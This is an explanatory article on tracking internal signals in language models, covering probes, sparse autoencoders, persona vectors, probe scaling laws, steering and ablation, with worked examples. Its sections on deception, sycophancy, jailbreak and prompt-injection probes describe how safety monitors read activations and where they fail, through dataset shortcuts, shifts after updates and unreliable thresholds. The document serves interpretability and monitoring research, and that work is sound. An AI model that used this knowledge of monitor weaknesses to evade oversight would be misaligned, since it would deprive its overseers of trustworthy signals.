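# Tracking a Neural Network's Internal Signals Through Training and Deployment

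## What is an internal signal, and what does tracking one involve?

An internal signal is a pattern in the numbers inside a neural network that varies with something of interest, such as the language of a text, the truth of a statement, or the network's tendency to refuse a request. Researchers look for these patterns because a network's outputs alone reveal little about how it produced them. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Tracking a signal means finding it and then continuing to read it as developers further train, release and update the network.

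Most of this work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process the tokens with a stack of similar layers.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and then passes that vector up through the layers. The vector that the network computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their result to the vector they receive instead of replacing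 it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns an incoming vector h into an outgoing one like this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running vector that, at any layer, equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Information stays in it until a later layer deletes it, so a researcher can often read the same property at many layers.

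The network is not linear, even though its layers add their outputs to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. Adding a vector v to the stream at layer 10 changes the input to every layer from 11 onward, and each of those layers then computes a different output through nonlinear functions. The resulting change at layer 20 is neither v nor any simple function of v. Methods that treat the stream as linear often still work, but the case for them has to come from their results, not from the architecture.

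### Neurons, directions and superposition

The simplest place to look for a signal is a single neuron, one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP. A neuron that is high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise would be a convenient signal for that word. Few neurons in language models are this specific, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors that may combine many entries.

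One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties it represents internally) than the space has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to fit five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. This leakage is called interference, and a network can tolerate it as long as few features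 are active together.

A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that a layer needs on the order of k² log m dimensions to store m features and read each one linearly, when at most k are active at a time. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but it roughly quadruples when the number active at once doubles.

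Superposition is less certain in large language models than the toy result may suggest. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, partly because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading a feature along a direction assumes that the network represents the feature as a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are represented this way. The strong version is that all features are, and that an activation is approximately the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input.

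*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models; days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object that no finding could refute the weak version, because it covers only "some" features and any counterexample can be counted as one of the others. They want each claim to name a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

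A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a labelled property from activations, and its success can depend on how researchers define the labels. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The activations encoded the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers tried first. The training data also matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but did not find it for rarer pairings such as company and CEO.

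### A reading worked by hand

In a three-dimensional example, a network might represent "refusal" along the direction a = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which has length 1, and "French text" along b = (0, 1, 0). Projecting an activation onto a means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The resulting number is the signal's reading.

| Input | Activation | Reading along a | Reading along p |
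|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at strength 3, English | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| No refusal, French at strength 3 | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both at strength 3 | (2, 4, 2) | 4 | 3 |

The reading along a is right for the English input but too high by 1 for both French inputs, because a overlaps with the French direction. The last column instead uses p = (3/4, 0, 3/4), which is perpendicular to the French direction, so the French feature doesn't affect the reading. Garg and colleagues likewise distinguish a feature's representation vector, along which the network writes the feature, from its probe vector, which reads it best. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. So a probe can read a feature well without pointing in the direction along which the network writes it.

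### Sparse autoencoders

The example assumed that someone already knew to look for refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to get a list of candidates without naming them beforehand. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero:

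z = ReLU(E h + b)

Here E is a matrix, b a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of that direction to add; c is another vector of constants. One entry of this learned dictionary is a latent. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

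loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, and a larger λ forces more of them to zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of z, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower its loss without becoming sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

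Only a few latents are meant to be active at once because any one passage involves very few of the vast number of concepts that language covers. Training doesn't label the latents, so a person, or more often another language model, has to look at the texts on which a latent is most active and guess what they have in common. Latents can also duplicate or absorb one another, so the dictionary is not a neutral inventory of the model.

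Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are strong at discovering concepts nobody thought to specify but weaker at detecting ones already specified. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers built on SAE latents did no better across 113 classification tasks than classifiers built directly on the activations.

### The stages of a model's life

A signal found in one version of a model may look different in the next, and a model goes through many versions during training and deployment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates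 its own responses and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Once deployed, the model receives inputs that nobody chose for research, and developers later update or replace it.

The order of fine-tuning stages varies between models. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a further alignment stage at the end. One line of OLMo 3 7B applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT. "Before and after fine-tuning" can therefore refer to different kinds of training in different studies.

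To compare points in this history, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at those points. Many developers publish only the finished model, so much of the evidence comes from a few unusually open projects. The release that accompanied *OLMo* (2024) included more than 500 pretraining checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports thousands of checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the practice to every stage of training and includes the data for each.

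### Finding, following and acting

To find a signal, researchers collect activations from a model with fixed weights, then use labels or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to pick out a direction or latent associated with the behaviour.

Following the signal is harder because both the inputs and the model can change. New inputs may differ from the ones that revealed the signal, as with the French text above. Further training may also change how the model represents it. Suppose training shifts refusal in the toy example to the direction (2/3, −2/3, 1/3). An input with refusal at strength 3 now produces the activation (2, −2, 1), and the old direction a gives a reading of 1.33 instead of 3, even though the network represents refusal as strongly as before. Researchers have to distinguish such a shift from a real decline, either by refitting the probe at each checkpoint or by using tools such as crosscoders,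 a kind of SAE that shares one set of latents across several checkpoints.

Acting on a reading means using it to decide whether to send a conversation to a human reviewer, block a response, or halt a training run. For these decisions, the consequences of each kind of mistake matter more than the signal's average quality.

### Decodable, used and predictive information

An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses that information to compute its output, or that the probe's reading predicts what the network will do. People often conflate these three claims, but experiments show that some can be true when others are false.

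To test whether a network uses a signal, a researcher has to intervene on the network's activations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a test on a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could decode many facts about the state of a puzzle. The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the activations by subtracting the direction multiplied by the probe's reading. This had about the same effect as removing random directions, so the network did not seem to depend on the probes' directions.

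A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a network doesn't use a layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that belong to the objects with ones from another run flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

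Being able to decode information from a signal does not mean that the signal predicts the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that always gives the first of two possible answers, although its internal score for the second determines exactly which answer is correct. A probe on that model would always find the correct answer, including when the model is wrong, but would not help predict the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a milder case in the human brain. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

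A signal can predict a behaviour even if the model doesn't use it to produce that behaviour. If a model usually refuses questions about poisons, a reading for "poison" will predict refusal whether or not the refusal computation draws on it. That may be good enough for an alarm, but if the signal doesn't help cause the refusal, the correlation may break when the inputs or the model change. Anyone who wants to change the behaviour by editing the signal needs evidence that the model uses it.

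### Measuring how well a signal separates cases

A probe gives each input a score. To act on the scores, someone must choose a threshold, and the probe flags every input that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Suppose a probe gives four harmful inputs scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless inputs scores of 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0. If it flags every input that scores 6 or higher, it flags three of the four harmful inputs and one of the five harmless ones, so the true-positive rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the false-positive rate to 0%, but also lowers the true-positive rate to 50%. With a threshold of 3, the probe flags every harmful input and two of the harmless ones, which raises the false-positive rate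 to 40%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The four harmful and five harmless inputs here form 20 pairs. The harmful inputs with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five harmless ones, the one with a score of 6 outscores four, and the one with a score of 3 outscores three. That makes 17 out of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

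Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss the kind of change that tracking is meant to detect. Suppose an update to the model adds 2 to every score. The order stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.85. The threshold of 6 still catches three of the four harmful inputs, but it now flags two of the five harmless ones, which raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 40%.

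## How do labelled examples reveal a signal for a chosen behaviour?

To track a chosen behaviour, researchers can collect examples with and without it, record the network's activations on both groups, and fit a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. Fitting the direction is easy, but it is much harder to show that it tracks the behaviour rather than some other difference between the groups.

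### Choosing the examples

The two groups of examples should differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. The strictest design uses minimal pairs, two texts that share every word except the ones that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets this way for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, each with up to a million labelled texts. In one pair from their truth dataset, the true text states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one states that he served in the United States Marine Corps. Each false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label. In their dataset of harmful requests, one text asks which printer can make passable twenty-pound notes at home, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money.

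Even when two examples are closely matched, it can be unclear what the label measures. In the sycophancy dataset, the user makes a claim and the assistant agrees in identical words whether the claim is true or false. Examples with false claims are labelled positive. Wu and Wei kept only facts that a small model judged correctly, so that agreeing with a false claim would look more like deference than ignorance. But a probe could still get a perfect score by detecting false claims, without detecting deference.

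### Fitting a direction

The simplest fit averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the difference-of-means direction is

d = (1/n₊) Σ h(positive) − (1/n₋) Σ h(negative)

and the reading for a new activation h is h·d / ‖d‖. A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector w and a constant b that turn an activation into a probability:

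P(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training makes the following loss small, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

loss = −Σ [y log P(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(h))] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second discourages large weights, which matters because an activation can have thousands of entries and a small dataset leaves many ways to separate the groups. (Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights instead sets many of them to zero.)

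The difference of means and a logistic probe can find different directions in the same data. In the toy network from before, the network writes refusal along a = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and French text along (0, 1, 0). Suppose the positive examples are an English and a French refusal, with activations (2, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 2), and the negative examples are English and French texts without refusal, with activations (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The difference of means is (2, 1, 2), which points in the same direction as a. A logistic probe with a weak penalty settles close to the direction (1, 0, 1), which separates the groups more cleanly because it ignores French. As the penalty λ grows, the probe's direction turns towards the difference of means.

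### Choosing a layer and combining tokens

Researchers also have to decide which layer and which tokens to read. Wu and Wei tested probes on every layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 100,000 labels from the truth dataset. The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way up at all seven sizes, and was layer 19 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Probes on the first layer did little better than chance. Picking the best of 28 layers by its test-set score makes that layer look better than it is, so the choice needs separate validation data.

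For a whole text, the probe has to turn many token activations into one score. It can read only the last token, since attention has had the chance to move information from the rest of the text into it. Otherwise it can compute a score sₜ = w·hₜ + b for each token t and combine them:

- the mean, (1/T) Σ sₜ, over all T tokens;
- the maximum, the highest sₜ in the text;
- an attention-weighted sum, Σ αₜ sₜ, in which the weights αₜ are positive, add up to 1 and are learned along with the probe. A common choice makes αₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ) for a learned vector q.

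Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long text, and taking the maximum can flag a text because of a single odd token. Wu and Wei's second design, a streaming probe adapted from Cunningham and colleagues (2026), reads all layers at once and smooths the scores before taking the maximum. Each smoothed score is 2/17 of the current token's score plus 15/17 of the previous smoothed score. In a 200-token text, one token with a score of 10 raises the smoothed score to only 1.2 if the rest score 0, but ten such tokens in a row raise it to 7.1. The plain means would be 0.05 and 0.5.

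The best choice of which tokens to read depends on how much labelled data there is. With 100 labels, reading the last token worked better than using learned weights over the last 64 positions on all three Qwen2.5 models in Wu and Wei's comparison. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights did better on all three, lowering the error (1 minus AUROC) by 0.025 to 0.046.

### From a trait description to a persona vector

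Many behaviours come without labelled texts. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, got round this by having the model write its own examples of a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Two later papers describe the procedure and reuse it: Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. For the trait "evil", described as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, the steps are:

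1. Write five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to. Also write 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
2. Have the model answer each question under each prompt, which gives 200 responses.
3. Ask another language model to score every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
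4. Average the activations over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in each group. The difference between the two group averages is the persona vector for that layer.
5. Add the vector to the model's activations at different layers while it writes, and keep the layer where this changes the behaviour most. Chen and colleagues searched at intervals of four layers and settled on layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

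The third step matters because a model told to be evil may refuse, and without the filter, its refusal would count as an example of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter necessary for finding a meaningful direction. They also had to change the prompts for base models, which aren't trained to follow a system prompt. The new prompts describe a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, then ask the model to continue a story about what Alex does.

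Because every positive response follows an instruction to behave badly, the vector may partly represent having received such an instruction. Researchers often train deception probes on pairs of contrasting instructions, and these probes show a related problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They concluded that the pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than patterns in particular deceptive content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave vectors that worked, but each brought out different facets of the trait. Two persona vectors with the same name may therefore not track quite the same thing when used to monitor fine-tuning.

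### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. Their tasks covered truth, sycophancy, harmful requests, policy violations, jailbreaks (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to make a model comply) and prompt injections (requests planted in documents, emails or tool outputs). Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

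With plenty of labels, the error depends on the size of the model. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the floor is

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For the streaming probe on the truth dataset, the Qwen2.5 models give A = 0.147 and α = 0.216, which means that doubling the size of the model lowers the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. With D labels, the error is higher than the floor:

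E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

Here B is about 3,400. Because D and N appear together as D√N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to bring the error the same fraction of the way from chance to that model's floor. For the 7-billion-parameter model, whose floor is 0.095, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. These figures are rough. The actual probe needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15, and across all Qwen2.5 sizes the formula's predictions were typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

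The number of labels needed varies much more between tasks. The following table shows how many the streaming probe needed to reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.85 in the earlier example with nine inputs.

| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 210,000 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Prompt injection | 30,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
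| Policy violation | not reached | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Truth | not reached | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | not reached | 61,000 | 1,400 |

The jailbreak dataset contains mostly the same requests as the first row, but wrapped in jailbreak prompts, which raises the number of labels needed for the 7B model from 330 to 61,000. A fifth of the jailbreak texts also disguise the request, for example with a letter-substitution cipher. No Qwen2.5 model could reach an error of 0.05 on truth, policy violations or jailbreaks, even with a million labels.

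A more complex probe helps only with enough data. For the 7B model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the streaming probe has 100,352. On the truth dataset, the smaller probe performed better at every model size when labels were scarce, and the streaming probe first outperformed it somewhere between 10,000 and 32,000 labels. Adding a hidden layer to the last-token probe made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

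The practical use of these laws is to plan a probe for a large model by fitting the constants on smaller ones. Wu and Wei's predictions for the next size up fell within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, against 54% for a straight line drawn through the two largest models. However, A, α and B differ between families and tasks, so each new case needs its own small-scale experiments. Developers also deploy fine-tuned models, not base models. When Wu and Wei applied the laws from the base Qwen2.5 models to the fine-tuned versions, the predicted error was too high in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. (They also probed checkpoints from pretraining, which bear on when signals appear.)

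### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Suppose someone trains the refusal probe only on French refusals and English texts that contain no refusal. The activations are (2, 4, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so both fitting methods give the direction (2, 4, 2). An English refusal at (2, 1, 2) and a harmless French text at (0, 3, 0) produce the same reading, 2.45. The probe would still score perfectly on any test set with the same flaw, because all the refusals there are in French and all the other texts are in English.

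Real datasets contain many such shortcuts. Wu and Wei examined 26 public safety datasets and could run a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on 14 of them. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. On half of these datasets, a streaming probe reached 0.90 with 32 labels, which suggests the labels were easy to guess from the wording.

Careful construction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. While a language model wrote the harmful and harmless requests for Wu and Wei's own dataset, a program tracked which words were appearing more often on one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. A round of edits cut this difference to 7,377. In the truth dataset, a few test questions ask for someone's given name,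 and the spelling often hints at the answer (Genichi Kawakami's given name is Gen'ichi). A classifier given only one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on those questions.

Text-only baselines are an easy way to catch these cases. If a bag-of-words classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network represents anything beyond the words. A strong language model is a different kind of baseline because it may understand the text as well as the probed network does. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compared deception probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were prompted to judge the same arguments. That comparison tests whether reading the activations is more accurate or costs less than having another model read the output.

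A second check is to test the probe on data built in a different way. Holding out random examples from the training set isn't enough, because they share its shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) ran eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on a dataset of anti-factual personas. All eight were linear and differed most in their training data. Several of the probes presented as deception detectors had in effect learned from labels for lies. One training set avoids an obvious shortcut by varying only the final response, which either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt, so the prompt can't be used to predict the label.

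A probe that fails on new data may have learned a shortcut, or the behaviour may not have a single signal. Natarajan and colleagues tried to find one probe for all kinds of deception and improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because a monitor doesn't normally know the type of deception in advance. Still, it suggests that "deception" covers several signals.

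### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising, especially when the labels belong to individual words, because the same words turn up in the training and test sets. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

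| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could have reached nearly the same accuracy on arbitrary tags, so its score is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

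Later papers disputed this interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task for every word in the training set, so the task is trivial, unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, which was all Hewitt and Liang had meant it to measure.

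Control tasks are also less useful when the label belongs to a whole text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to that problem and instead uses training and test sets with no words in common. Wu and Wei also ran no control tasks and relied on minimal pairs. A control task would not have exposed the French probe above, because that probe reads a real property of the text, though the wrong one, rather than memorising.

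### Steering and ablation

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the network may not use the signal the probe detects, as with the Sudoku-solving network. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and observing the behaviour.

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model is running. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, the change is

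h ← h + c · μ · d / ‖d‖

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. Setting c to 0.5 thus adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. If the trait becomes stronger, the direction can influence the behaviour. But almost any large push will change what a model writes, so a fair test includes random directions of the same length and checks that the text still makes sense. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering made responses incoherent, especially when it amplified a trait. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the damage: for all but one trait, scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed within 0.5% even when the model's responses had fallen apart.

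Steering can also show where in a network a direction affects behaviour. Izawa and colleagues extracted persona vectors from each layer's attention and MLP outputs. For nearly every trait, adding the vector back had a substantial effect at only one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it at the MLP outputs had very little effect, even though those outputs also differed between the two groups of responses.

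Successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, since the push may be larger than anything the model would produce by itself. It also doesn't show that a method has found the best representation. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals or days of the week. None of them consistently steered four models better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

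Ablation tests the other direction of cause, by removing the signal from activations that the model produced normally:

h ← h − (h·d / ‖d‖²) · d

If removing the probe's direction, d, weakens the behaviour more than removing random directions does, the model was probably relying on something along d. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information along other directions, or d may be almost perpendicular to the direction along which the network writes the feature, in which case removing d leaves the feature nearly intact. Removing the difference-of-means direction as well is a useful second test, since with well-balanced examples it lies closer to the direction the network writes along.

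## How does sparse regression pick a few features out of thousands?

A probe fitted as in the previous section puts some weight on every entry of an activation. With thousands of entries, it is hard to tell what each weight contributes. Sparse regression looks for a probe that uses only a few of the candidate variables, and the list of variables it keeps is itself a result. The candidate variables are the columns given to the regression, which may be neurons or SAE latents.

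A short list is easier to turn into a hypothesis, because a person can read the texts on which each of nine neurons is most active. It can also reduce a monitor's computation. Reading nine latents of a standard SAE takes nine rows of the encoder matrix instead of, say, 131,000. (The variant that keeps only the K largest entries loses this advantage, because the monitor has to compute them all to find the largest.) A short list also limits overfitting. With more variables than labelled texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

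### Best subset, lasso and elastic net

Let X be a table with one row per text and one column per candidate variable, y the list of targets, and β the list of coefficients. The best-subset problem states the goal directly:

minimise ‖y − Xβ‖², with at most k nonzero entries in β

The difficulty is the number of subsets. One of the models below has 348,160 neurons, and there are about 2 × 10⁴⁴ ways to choose nine of them. The lasso replaces the limit on the count with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients:

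minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it by moving steadily downhill, even with a very large number of columns. A larger λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squares:

minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₁ Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σ βⱼ²

With λ₁ = 0, only the squared penalty remains. This is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps them all. For yes-or-no labels, researchers replace the squared error with the logistic loss from the previous section. They also usually rescale the columns first, because multiplying a column by 10 divides the coefficient needed for the same predictions by 10, which reduces the lasso penalty on that variable.

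### Soft thresholding

When the variables are uncorrelated, a short calculation shows how the lasso produces exact zeros. Suppose every column has mean zero and a sum of squares of 1, and let gⱼ = xⱼ·y measure how strongly column j varies with the target. Then

‖y − Xβ‖² = ‖y‖² − 2 Σ gⱼβⱼ + Σ βⱼ²

There are no terms that mix two coefficients, so each one can be solved separately. For a single variable, the lasso minimises

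β² − 2gβ + λ|β|

For positive β, the slope of this expression is 2β − 2g + λ, which is zero at β = g − λ/2. If g is less than λ/2, the slope is positive for every positive β, and moving away from zero only makes matters worse. The same argument works for negative β with the signs reversed. The solution is

β̂ = sign(g) · max(|g| − λ/2, 0)

This rule is soft thresholding. It removes every variable with |g| below λ/2 and pulls the others towards zero by the same amount. The elastic net's solution is this value divided by 1 + λ₂. For three variables with g equal to 3, 1.2 and −0.4, the methods give:

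| Method | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Best subset, k = 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ₂ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The lasso picks the right two variables here but underestimates both coefficients. A common correction is to refit the chosen variables without the penalty.

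Soft thresholding also explains the form of the SAE encoder. With a fixed dictionary, the SAE's loss for one activation is a lasso problem in which the dictionary directions are the columns. If those directions were perpendicular and the entries of z couldn't be negative, each entry would be the activation's projection onto its direction minus λ/2, or zero if that result was negative. A ReLU encoder computes this. Real dictionaries have overlapping directions, so the encoder only approximates the lasso solution, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) point out in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The approximation error can be large. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with about 3,000 known features. Solving for z separately on each input, with the dictionary held fixed, raised the average correlation with the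 true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98.

### Searching neurons with k-sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such probes to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a passage, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people.

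The simplest ways to choose the k neurons score each neuron separately, either by the difference between its average activations in the two classes or by its mutual information with the label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). Another method ranks neurons by the size of their coefficients in a lasso-type probe. Gurnee and colleagues added two more. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients, refits, and repeats with a smaller k each time. Optimal sparse probing finds the provably best subset of k neurons, but it is feasible only for small k and after a first filter has reduced the number of candidates. They refitted an ordinary logistic probe on the neurons chosen by each method.

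In the early layers, properties were spread over several polysemantic neurons. For instance, no single neuron represented the phrase "social security", but a few neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases could identify it together. Measurements of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used superposition much more than the rest. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad properties, such as whether the text was Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but while some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer ones, and many didn't change.

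Even a good one-neuron probe doesn't establish what the neuron represents. If the positive examples are politicians' names and the negative ones are random words, a neuron for people in general will do nearly as well as a neuron for politicians. Precision, the share of flagged examples that have the property, and recall, also called the true-positive rate, help distinguish such neurons. A neuron that responds to all people would have high recall but low precision as a politician detector, while one that responds only to French nouns would have high precision but low recall as a detector of French.

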